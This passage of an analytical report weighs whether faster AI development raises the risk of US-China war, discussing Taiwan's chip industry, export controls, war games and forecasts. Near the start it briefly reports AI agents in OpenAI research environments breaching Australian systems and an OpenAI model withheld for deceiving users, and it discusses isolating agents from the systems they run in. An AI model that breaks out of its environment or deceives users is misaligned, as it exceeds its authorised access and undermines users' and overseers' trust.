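The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September is meant for this kind of case, but the Australian timeline shows its limits. OpenAI did not know about the June breach until mid-August, so it could not have warned anyone for about eight weeks. It then waited nearly four more weeks to tell Australia because it wanted to give a full account. A duty to report preliminary findings could remove most of the second delay, but only better monitoring can shorten the first. If the victim notices the intrusion before the developer does, its government can use the channel, but the other government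 will also be learning of the intrusion for the first time.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments, so agents work from saved copies of web pages. Aviv Nahum, who runs the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that the system containing an agent must be independent of the agent. Such strong isolation would reduce the risk of an accidental international incident whether AI development was fast or slow.

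OpenAI could have used saved pages from the start, so the breaches are reasonable evidence that the company tested powerful agents without enough precautions. It is less certain that competition was the reason. In late September OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it tended to deceive users, which suggests that commercial pressure does not always override safety concerns. The breaches did not cause a conflict between states, so they too leave open whether racing leads to war.

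### Planning to stop a Chinese project

Public debate about attacking data centres sharpened in August 2026, when Jacob Stokes published a CNAS study of how AGI could affect competition between the United States and China. Stokes recommends that officials rehearse a crisis to work out when and how Washington could intervene to keep China from building AGI, but he does not recommend bombing.

Wilkins quotes Stokes's view that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes is much more worried about military strikes, which he describes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. At an online event, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies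 should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He therefore wants officials to take strikes seriously as a possibility, but he is far from advising an attack.

Press summaries often lost this distinction. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) presents bombing as Stokes's advice in its headline. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026) also treats the strikes as a recommendation. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and does not represent the OECD's official views. Wilkins's headline, that it is time to "consider" strikes, is more accurate.

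The stronger version also reached Chinese readers. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal China.com, calls the idea "reckless in the extreme" in its headline and says there that the think tank proposed military strikes. Its summary says, more carefully, that the study openly discusses strikes among other extreme measures. A headline on a news portal is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think, but officials in Beijing could easily come across the claim in this form. If they believed it, they would have more reason to hide or disperse their AI projects.

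The CNAS study's other recommendations make its position look less warlike. Stokes wants diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and better ways to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. A government that thinks it can copy a rival's AGI has less reason to bomb it. Mueller similarly suggested that China might prefer stealing American AI to sabotaging it.

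An exercise might show officials that intervention would be very hard to time. Stokes describes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. He accepts that these phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. The United States might then discover that China had already passed the stage at which an attack could help, or it might attack a project that was nowhere near AGI.

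Planning does not have to make an attack more likely. American officials who studied preventive attacks on the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War advised against them, and a good exercise could bring out similar objections before a crisis. But an exercise that produced a plausible plan for disabling Chinese data centres might give a frightened president the option that Kennedy lacked when he considered attacking China.

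## Taiwan's chip industry as a cause of war

Most of the chips in America's largest AI data centres come from factories in Taiwan, a self-governing island about 160 kilometres from mainland China. A Chinese leader who wanted to hold back American AI would therefore have a much closer target than the data centres themselves. But the dispute over Taiwan is older than its chip industry and could lead to war even without AI. This section is about whether the chips make that war more likely, and whether faster AI adds to their effect.

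### Where advanced chips come from

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's advanced chips differ because they measure different things, though the figure people usually quote is 90 per cent. The estimate most relevant to an AI race is in the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, which puts Taiwan's share of the advanced processors used for AI at about 90 per cent. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) gives a similar figure for the most advanced chips of all kinds, but for one company, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which also has factories abroad. The market research firm TrendForce (2025), using a broader definition of "advanced", put Taiwan's share of world capacity at 71 per cent in 2021 and expected it to fall to 58 per cent by 2030.

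TSMC's customers can't simply send their designs to another manufacturer, because each manufacturer's process has its own rules and much of the design work has to be done again. Its competitors Intel and Samsung both brought out chips of the newest generation in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Customers have still kept choosing TSMC. Its share of the contract chipmaking market reached a record 72.5 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, Focus Taiwan reports, and AI orders helped fill its most advanced production lines.

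New factories are going up elsewhere. The industry names each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more densely packed circuits.

| Factory | Generation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Arizona | 4 nm | Producing |
| TSMC, second in Arizona | 3 nm | Volume production from late 2027 |
| TSMC, third in Arizona | 2 nm class | Equipment arrives from September 2027 |
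| TSMC, second in Kumamoto, Japan | 3 nm | Production from December 2028 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido, Japan | 2 nm | Some production in 2028, some in 2029 or later |
| SMIC, China | 5–7 nm class | Producing |

The Arizona plans are the largest by far. In July 2026, TSMC raised its American commitment by $100 billion to $265 billion. The money will pay for 12 factories and a research centre, according to *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026). Only the first factory is producing so far. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fourth had only reached site preparation by July. AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins them to their memory, and in 2025 TSMC was still sending wafers from Arizona to Taiwan for this step.

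Japan's contribution will be small at first. Newtalk's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026) puts the first phase of TSMC's Kumamoto plant at 6,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that chips are cut from). TSMC's company-wide 3 nm target is 165,000 a month, according to Zeng (2026) of the research firm IDC, so the first phase would add less than 4 per cent of that. Rapidus, a newer Japanese company, had a working prototype in July but no customer committed to buying in volume (James, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, 2026), and it has since postponed some of its mass production (Mark, *Everybody wants to be the next TSMC*, 2026).

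American export controls keep China from buying the machines that print the densest circuits, and Epoch AI expects Chinese replacements only after 2030. Until then, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will probably not get past the equivalent of 5 nm, and the best process at Taiwan's TSMC will stay about twice as dense.

TrendForce forecasts that the American share of advanced chipmaking capacity will be 22 per cent in 2030, while a projection reported by SemiMedia puts it at 28 per cent. TrendForce made its forecast before the latest Arizona expansion, so the higher figure may be more accurate. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwan's government has called that "impossible", and it is probably right, given how long the first Arizona factory took.

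### Why a captured factory would stop producing

China could not gain TSMC's output by occupying its factories. In a 2022 interview with CNN, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and its engineers service them. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals, and American firms supply much of the software. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments would probably all stop supplies to an occupied Taiwan.

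Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that ASML could also disable its machines in Taiwan remotely. Even without sabotage, a fairly ordinary interruption can do lasting damage. After a winter storm cut power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company needed more than a month to return to normal, although its suppliers gave it their full help.

Many of the skilled staff might also flee or refuse to work. Chinese engineers could still study the machines in a captured factory, and some TSMC employees might cooperate. That might speed up Chinese chipmaking over several years, but it would not replace the advanced chips that the world lost in the first week. A war for Taiwan's chips would therefore make sense mainly as a way to keep others from having them.

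### The silicon shield

In 2000 the journalist Craig Addison popularised the idea that chips protect Taiwan, which he called the "silicon shield". The theory is that China will not attack because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan because American companies need them. If either claim is true, Taiwan becomes safer as the world depends more on its factories.

The best evidence for the claim about China is the likely cost of a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output. The estimate included the effects of lost chips, disrupted shipping, trade sanctions and a shock to financial markets.

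| Loss of output in the first year | War | Blockade only |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10% | 5% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12.2% |
| China | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| United States | 6.7% | 3.3% |

In both cases China loses about two and a half times as large a share of its economy as the United States does. The estimate predates most of the current spending on AI, so the loss from missing chips would probably be larger now, especially for the United States. But much of China's loss would come from sanctions and interrupted trade, which would follow a war even if Taiwan made no chips. The economic cost, of which chips are only one part, is a good reason for Beijing to avoid war.

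It's hard to test whether the shield works. China has not invaded since TSMC was founded in 1987, but it did not invade in the four decades before that either. Governments have also gone to war despite heavy economic losses. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 while Europe was its main customer for natural gas. A leader who expects a short war, or who values the territory more than several years of growth, may accept such losses.

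American dependence on Taiwan's chips is only one of Washington's reasons to help Taiwan. The United States threatened to use force in the Taiwan Strait in the 1950s, long before Taiwan made chips, and a 1979 law commits it to selling Taiwan defensive weapons but not to fighting. Dependence could also make Washington more cautious. If a war would close the chip factories no matter who won, an American president might prefer a bad settlement that kept them open.

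### Export controls and China's stake in the factories

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia designs most of the restricted chips, and TSMC makes them. If China cannot buy the best chips made in Taiwan, it has less to lose if production stops, so export controls could weaken its incentive to avoid a war over the island.

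The controls have left China far behind in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese AI chip company, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In computing power, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022, and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* forecasts that this share will fall to about 2 per cent in 2027. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

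Satellite photographs show part of the gap in computing power between China and the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units in photographs of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power the buildings could use. Combining this with chip sales records, they estimate that the campus holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the campus will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

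This comparison covers only two sites, and a country can train good models on many smaller ones. But Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger, so a hidden Chinese site on the scale of Colossus seems unlikely.

China is less cut off from Taiwan's factories than these figures suggest. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the main chip at Horinger, found processors made by TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled these processors, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this at the equivalent of 1 million H100s now and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The amount rented now is more than the computing power Huawei will produce this year, and the rented machines run largely on Taiwanese-made chips.

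Washington has also loosened the controls on Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that 3 million of these chips would give China more computing power than its own industry could make before 2028 or 2029. It opposes the sales for that reason, as do CNAS researchers, who think the sales threaten one of America's main advantages. They may be right about the effect on the race, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so each sale also gives China a slightly stronger reason to want TSMC's factories there to keep running.

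People who fear that export controls could cause a war often cite 1941, when the United States cut off Japan's oil and Japan attacked, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The comparison has some force, because a state may fight rather than accept a slow loss of strength. But seizing chip factories would not let China make advanced chips in the way that seizing oilfields let Japan pump oil. Losing access to the newest AI chips would also not leave China's ships without fuel, as the oil embargo threatened to do to Japan's. China has so far responded to the controls with measures much cheaper than war: subsidising its own industry, smuggling chips and renting computers.

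Export controls therefore weaken a reason for peace more than they create a reason to attack. How much they weaken it is uncertain, because Chinese factories still use many less advanced Taiwanese chips in phones, cars and computers. TrendForce expects Taiwan's share of older types of chip to fall from 53 per cent in 2021 to 30 per cent in 2030, partly because China is building its own. China's dependence on Taiwan for these chips would shrink even if Washington lifted every control.

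### Denying chips to a rival

A state that is losing the race might attack or blockade Taiwan to stop its rival from getting chips. Under bargaining theory, this is the most worrying link between AI and Taiwan, because it gives a declining state a way to act against its decline. In the game Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players who invaded Taiwan mostly wanted the chips for themselves. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war, but they say so only briefly and do not explain how.

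Epoch AI's figures show why disrupting Taiwan's chip production might appeal to Beijing. This year Nvidia is producing about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. If a war stopped 90 per cent of Nvidia's production and left Huawei's alone, the ratio would fall to less than 3 to 1. The calculation leaves out other American chip designers and Nvidia's sales outside the United States, and assumes that nobody bombs Chinese factories. But nothing else China could do would shrink the gap in new chips so much.

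Stopping the production of new chips would not affect those already running, however. If American data centres held the equivalent of 20 million H100s when production stopped, China would need about 23 years to make as many at Huawei's present rate, or a little over two years at ten times that rate. China would still be behind, and would have to catch up during a war and under much heavier sanctions. If American AI were already close to automating AI research, the existing data centres might be enough to achieve it.

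Denying a rival Taiwan's chips, like attacking a nuclear programme, would work best years in advance, when the evidence for doing so was weakest. A blockade would work more slowly and with less violence, but Washington could respond by releasing stockpiled chips to its most important projects. For a government worried mainly about one American model, hacking the company that developed it would take far fewer resources than fighting over Taiwan.

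The United States could also want to deny chips to China. In the 2021 article "Broken Nest", the American strategists Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded. The threat is meant to deter an invasion by depriving China of the factories, but it can only deter a government that wants them. Beijing might also not believe the threat, because carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's own economy. The threat adds little if an invasion would stop the factories from working anyway.

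### New factories and the American commitment

The United States might care less about what happened to Taiwan if it could get its chips from Arizona, and many Taiwanese fear this. The Stimson Center says the Trump administration's forceful campaign to move production has reduced their trust in the United States and raised doubts about the silicon shield. Trump has also called the island a "negotiating chip", according to the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy*. If Beijing concluded that Washington was losing interest, it might expect an invasion to go unopposed.

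Production is unlikely to move far enough for this in the next few years. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) quotes J. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce Department official, who expects TSMC to keep "the crown jewels in Taiwan" even as Arizona's share grows. The economic research firm Haver Analytics goes further and argues that foreign factories strengthen Taiwan's position, because the leading research and pilot production stay on the island. A factory in Arizona can keep making today's chips without Taiwan for a while, but the next generations of chips depend on engineers in Taiwan.

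The Taiwanese also have a strong interest in keeping the industry. Chips make up about a fifth of Taiwan's economy, according to DW, and the AI boom could bring growth of up to 10 per cent this year.

Spreading production has a less familiar effect that favours peace, because it reduces what China would gain by cutting off Nvidia's supply. In the earlier calculation, a war that stopped 90 per cent of Nvidia's output cut its lead over Huawei to less than 3 to 1. If the war stopped only 58 per cent, which is TrendForce's forecast for Taiwan's broader share in 2030, the lead would still be about 11 to 1. Factories abroad could therefore make a Chinese attack for the sake of AI less likely, but they could also make an American defence of Taiwan less likely. Which effect is larger depends on why Beijing would attack.

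### What Beijing wants

The Chinese government hardly mentions chips when it explains its motives for seeking unification with Taiwan. China's Anti-Secession Law of 2005 allows force if Taiwan secedes, if a major event would lead to secession, or if the chances of peaceful unification are exhausted. A 2022 government white paper describes unification as a historic mission of the Communist Party and as essential to national rejuvenation. According to the Chinese readout of a November 2025 phone call, Xi told Trump that Taiwan's return to China was an important part of the post-war international order. Governments can hide their motives in official statements, but these statements have been consistent for a long time, and China fought over Taiwan-held islands in the 1950s, before Taiwan had a chip industry.

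Some Chinese commentators do talk about Taiwan's chip industry. In 2022, Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a state-backed research centre in Beijing, said that if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia, China must seize TSMC. Her speech shows that the idea circulates among people close to the government, but not that leaders share it. She also presented the seizure as a response to sanctions, not as a way to win a race for AGI.

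American intelligence agencies also treat the problem as mainly political. Their annual assessment of March 2026 concluded that Chinese leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China's armed forces said that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The two findings are compatible, since the first concerns intentions and the second capabilities. American companies expect the decisive years of the AI contest to begin around 2027, so both findings would be surprising if that contest were driving Beijing's plans.

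David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the White House adviser of the same name) argued in 2023 that Beijing would decide whether to attack Taiwan on political and security grounds, and that its need for Taiwanese chips would not hold it back. This seems right, and it means that chips do less both to prevent war and to cause it. If Beijing cares mostly about sovereignty, the "silicon shield" protects Taiwan less than its supporters hope, and Beijing is less tempted to attack to deny chips to its rivals than the computing gap suggests.

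A secondary motive can still matter when a decision is close. If Xi thought an invasion had a fair chance of success but was not quite worth the risk, the belief that it would also slow American AI by several years might persuade him to invade. He would have to believe this strongly, and so far there is little public sign that Chinese leaders do. This would change if they came to see superintelligence as a threat to the party's survival, because AI would then be a matter of sovereignty too.

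### War games of an invasion and a blockade

Beijing's willingness to fight also depends on whether it expects to win. The best-known public study of that question is *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham wrote for CSIS in January 2023. They ran 24 rounds of a war game in which China tried to invade Taiwan in 2026. In most rounds, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing, and Taiwan remained self-governing.

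In the war games, even when the United States won, it typically lost two aircraft carriers, between 10 and 20 other large warships and about 3,200 people in three weeks of fighting. Japan lost more than 100 aircraft and 26 warships. China lost about 10,000 people and most of its amphibious fleet, and the fighting left Taiwan's economy in ruins. When Taiwan had to fight without American help, China conquered it.

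The defence depended on Taiwan resisting, the United States joining in within days and using its bases in Japan, and American aircraft having enough long-range anti-ship missiles. If Beijing doubts that all of these conditions would be met, it may expect to do better than it did in the games. The greatest danger of the United States losing interest in Taiwan is that it could raise such doubts.

As with other war games, these results are not probabilities. CSIS chose the scenarios, ran some more often than others and built the rules partly on judgements about weapons that nobody has used against a modern opponent. The game began after China had decided to invade, so it cannot show how likely that decision is or whether AI would affect it. It also left out nuclear weapons.

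The same three researchers added nuclear weapons in a series of 15 games published in December 2024. The pressure to use them was greatest when the Chinese team faced a defeat that might threaten the Communist Party's rule. A war over Taiwan could thus become nuclear for reasons unrelated to AI. The players needed diplomacy and a way for China to back down more than they needed nuclear threats.

Many specialists consider a blockade more likely to succeed than an invasion. In a CSIS survey published in January 2024, only 26 per cent of American experts and 17 per cent of Taiwanese experts thought China could carry out an effective invasion, while a majority of each group thought it could impose a blockade. In *Lights Out?* (July 2025), CSIS ran 26 blockade games and found that a blockade would be damaging and risky for China. In the games, escalation was hard to contain once ships came under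 threat.

Energy was Taiwan's main weakness in those games. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' worth of natural gas, and TSMC alone uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity. A blockade could therefore stop chip production without damaging any factories. A blockade is also a better tool than an invasion for bargaining over AI, because China could lift it. Beijing might, for example, demand an end to export controls in return for letting fuel through. CSIS did not test that case, and a game that did would be useful.

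### How the pace of AI affects the danger

Faster AI makes advanced chips more valuable immediately, but new chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, the factories it promised in July 2026 would start production around 2031. If AI companies automate their own research by 2028, as some of their leaders expect, the most dangerous period for a shift in power will come while Taiwan still makes most of the world's AI chips. If they reached that point in the mid-2030s instead, a war over Taiwan would cut off much less of America's supply.

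A slower pace would also delay some of the new factories, because demand for AI is helping to pay for them. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, has said that the company does not normally add capacity for a generation of chips after reaching its target, but is doing so for 3 nm because of AI (TrendForce, *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand*, 2026). Newtalk reports that TSMC had planned to make older types of chip at its second Kumamoto factory but switched to 3 nm because it expected more demand for AI. Tariffs and fear of a war would still keep production spreading beyond Taiwan, so slower AI would probably delay that spread less than it would delay the growth in the chips' value.

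TrendForce's forecast has Taiwan's share falling from 71 to 58 per cent over nine years, a decline of about 2 per cent a year. If the value of advanced chips grows faster than that, the amount at stake in Taiwan increases even as its share falls. TSMC's sales rose by 12 per cent in one quarter this year. Sales are a poor measure of strategic value, but the gap between this growth and the decline in share is large enough to suggest that the stakes will rise at any likely pace of AI progress, though less steeply at a slower pace.

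If faster AI makes Taiwan's chips more valuable, it raises both China's losses from a war and the harm China could do to the United States by starting one. Which rises more depends on how the chips are divided between the two countries. Suppose a year of Taiwan's AI chips is worth 100, with 10 going to China and 90 to the United States. If a war stopped production, China would lose 10 and the United States 90, a relative gain of 80 for China. If faster AI doubled the chips' value, China would lose 20 and the United States 180, and China's relative gain would rise to 160. If the two countries shared the chips equally, the doubling would raise China's loss from 50 to 100 and give it no relative gain.

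Faster AI is therefore most dangerous for Taiwan when strict export controls accompany it, a combination that many people in Washington want. The controls may still be worthwhile, since they slow China's military use of AI and give the United States more room to slow down. But they may also leave China with less reason to keep Taiwan's factories running, and any assessment of the controls should include that risk.

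A slower pace of AI development would prolong the years in which China could see itself falling behind, though it would fall behind more gradually. A slower pace would not in itself prolong the dispute over Taiwan, because Beijing's claim doesn't depend on AI and would not lapse when someone built AGI. By the mid-2030s, China may have its own advanced chipmaking machines. It would then need Taiwan less, so the fear of losing Taiwan's chips would do less to deter an attack. But it would also have less reason to stop American production, because it would no longer be so far behind.

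On balance, slower AI probably makes a war over Taiwan a little less likely, mainly because it weakens the case for denying a rival Taiwan's chips while production is so concentrated there. The effect is small compared with the danger from Taiwan's political status, and it depends on the length of the delay. A one-year pause would leave almost every advanced factory where it is now, while a five-year delay would give the new Arizona factories time to open, provided that TSMC kept building them.

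## Forecasts of war and estimates of its deaths

If slower AI would make a war over Taiwan a little less likely, the number of expected deaths it would prevent depends partly on how likely the war was to begin with. Cutting a 25 per cent risk by a tenth prevents more expected deaths than cutting a 1 per cent risk by half. Forecasters have estimated the chance of such a war and of nuclear war, and other researchers have estimated how many people each would kill. There seems to be no published forecast of how either risk would change with the pace of AI.

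### How likely forecasters think a war is

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts. Between March and May 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them said 1 per cent or less, and another quarter said 18.5 per cent or more.

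Some of the same people answered questions about China. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of its users, has run similar questions, among them *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) and *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*

| Event | Who answered, and when | Forecast | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan before 2030 | Experts, spring 2024 | 25% | 4.9% |
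| China invades Taiwan before 2030 | Superforecasters, spring 2024 | 19% | 3.6% |
| US-China fighting kills over 500 in one year, before 2030 | Experts, spring 2024 | 10% | 1.8% |
| US-China fighting kills over 500 in one year, before 2030 | Superforecasters, spring 2024 | 6% | 1.1% |
| US-China war before 2035 | 575 Metaculus users, November 2025 | 15% | 1.8% |
| Nuclear conflict between any of the US, China and Taiwan before 2035 | 28 Metaculus users, November 2025 | 1.5% | 0.2% |
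| World war before 2050 | About 3,300 Metaculus users, around October 2025 | 22% | 1.0% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 110 experts, spring 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| Nuclear weapons kill over 10 million people by 2045 | 41 superforecasters, spring 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |

The 2024 survey put its China questions to only some participants. Williams and colleagues had usable answers from 36 experts and 11 superforecasters on how an invasion would change the risk of nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought an invasion would make a catastrophe 2.3 times as likely.

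The last column spreads each forecast evenly over its period, using

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1/years)

Spreading the risk evenly across years is reasonable for a danger that stays about the same from year to year, but misleading for Taiwan. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think China will wait for Taiwan's 2028 election, hoping for a friendlier government, and that anti-corruption purges have held back its armed forces. They think Beijing may consider force after the election if the pro-independence party wins again. If the whole 25 per cent risk fell in 2028 and 2029, it would be about 13 per cent in each of those years and zero before. Some AI company leaders expect to have automated AI research in those same years.

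None of these questions covers a blockade of Taiwan, which many specialists think China could carry out more easily than an invasion. A blockade would count towards the Metaculus figure only if it led to a war with the United States, so the table leaves out much of the danger to chip supplies.

Another well-known survey, *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), sounds more alarming. It asked 447 strategists and foresight experts in November and December 2025 about the coming decade. Seventy per cent expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, up from 50 per cent two years earlier, and more than 40 per cent expected another world war. These figures are shares of respondents and cannot be used in a calculation as probabilities. If every respondent thought an invasion 55 per cent likely, for example, all of them might say they expected one. The two-year rise in the Taiwan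 figure probably does mean experts have become more worried.

The probabilities are rough. Metaculus users gave a US-China war a 15 per cent chance before 2035 and the same chance before 2050, which would leave no risk between 2035 and 2050. Only 60 people answered the question about 2050, and they were probably not the same people who answered the one about 2035. Most of these forecasts also predate the summits and the new AI dialogue of 2026, and the second war with Iran.

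*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. This gives little reason to discard either the experts' 5 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent, but also little reason to trust them, because accuracy about 2024 is weak evidence of accuracy about 2045. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions with horizons of one to six months.

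Older surveys gave higher figures. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2 per cent a year. No attack came, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, since it implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack. The estimate also covered any nuclear attack, including one by terrorists, so it isn't directly comparable with one for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people.

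Experts who chose to answer on China and the United States gave the pair a median 15 per cent chance of being the main cause of a nuclear catastrophe, if one happened, and other experts gave it 10 per cent. Multiplying these figures by the 5 per cent worldwide risk gives a 0.5 to 0.75 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused mainly by the pair by 2045. Multiplying medians is crude, but the result is a better starting point for an argument about AI rivalry than the worldwide figure.

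### Forecasts that mention AI

The closest thing to a forecast of war conditional on AI is a Metaculus question, *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In 2024, 36 forecasters put the probability at 10 per cent. By October 2025, 60 forecasters put it at 8 per cent, according to the list of similar questions beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025).

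Read literally, the question also counts a world war that happens before AGI. The site's general forecast implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year, which would reach 8 per cent in about eight years. Forecasters who expected AGI in about 2028 would therefore be predicting no extra danger from it, and those who expected it later would be predicting slightly less danger than usual. Sixty answers are too few to conclude much from, especially as users of the larger world war question list the approach of AGI among the factors that make such a war more likely.

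A useful question would compare the chance of war over the same years under faster and slower AI progress, such as the chance of war by 2040 if AGI arrives by 2030 and if it arrives after 2035. Even good answers could make early AGI look safer than it is, because war can itself delay AGI. A war over Taiwan in 2028, for example, would cut off chips and delay AGI, so futures with late AGI would include many in which a war had caused the delay.

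When Williams and colleagues asked about policies, they told participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. On that basis, the median expert estimated that a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent, and the median superforecaster estimated 15 per cent. Forecasters could estimate the effect of a two-year slowdown in AI in the same way.

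For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, both from any source and directly from AI. The panel was not asked how faster AI would change the risk of war, and a war that broke out because one state feared another's AI might not count as a direct effect. For now, every figure in the table is a total risk, and the added risk of war from faster AI could be a large part of it, a tiny part or even negative.

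### How often wars happen and how large they become

The historical record is another, weak check on the forecasts. The last war between American and Chinese forces was the Korean War, which ended in 1953. If the risk of another had been 4 per cent a year since then, the chance of avoiding one for 73 years would have been about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year the chance would have been 48 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 93 per cent. This long peace counts against a very high risk, but it does little to show whether the risk is the forecasters' 1 or 2 per cent or much lower.

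Wars also differ enormously in size. Aaron Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, analysed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The two world wars caused more than three-quarters of all the battle deaths. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, the sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a war kills more than x people is proportional to

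x^(−0.53)

Under this rule, wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. A war that has killed 10,000 soldiers has about a 9 per cent chance of going on to kill a million, and nearly a 3 per cent chance of killing 10 million. Each tenfold range of war sizes adds about three times as much to the average death toll as the range below it, so the average depends almost entirely on the largest wars. Without some upper limit, such as the number of people alive, the average would be infinite.

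Metaculus users seem to expect something similar. Alongside the 15 per cent chance of a US-China war before 2050, 87 users gave a 49 per cent chance that armed conflict between the two countries would kill at least 100 people by then. A commenter on *War Between the US and China*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also puts much of the probability of conflict between 100 and 25,000 deaths. Most clashes would be small, and the rare large one would account for most of the expected deaths.

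Clauset also found that a calm like the one since 1945 would quite often occur by chance even if the risk of war were unchanging. The calm would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence that large wars have become less likely. In his data, a new war began about every 1.9 years, and about half of the wars caused more than 7,000 battle deaths. Combined with the power law, these figures imply a roughly 0.4 per cent chance each year of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War.

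In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller found that states started conflicts less often after the Cold War, but he found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once they began. He measured deaths against the populations of the countries fighting, which answers the objection that a more populous world will naturally have larger wars. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård disagreed in 2020. They used the full range of war sizes instead of the largest wars alone, and found that battle deaths had probably shifted down around 1950.

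These findings are partly compatible, because ordinary wars may have become smaller while the risk of a huge one stayed the same. There have been too few huge wars to settle the question statistically any time soon. The statistics also provide little evidence about the effects of nuclear weapons, which may make wars between great powers rarer but the worst of them far larger than any in Clauset's data.

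### Deaths in a conventional war

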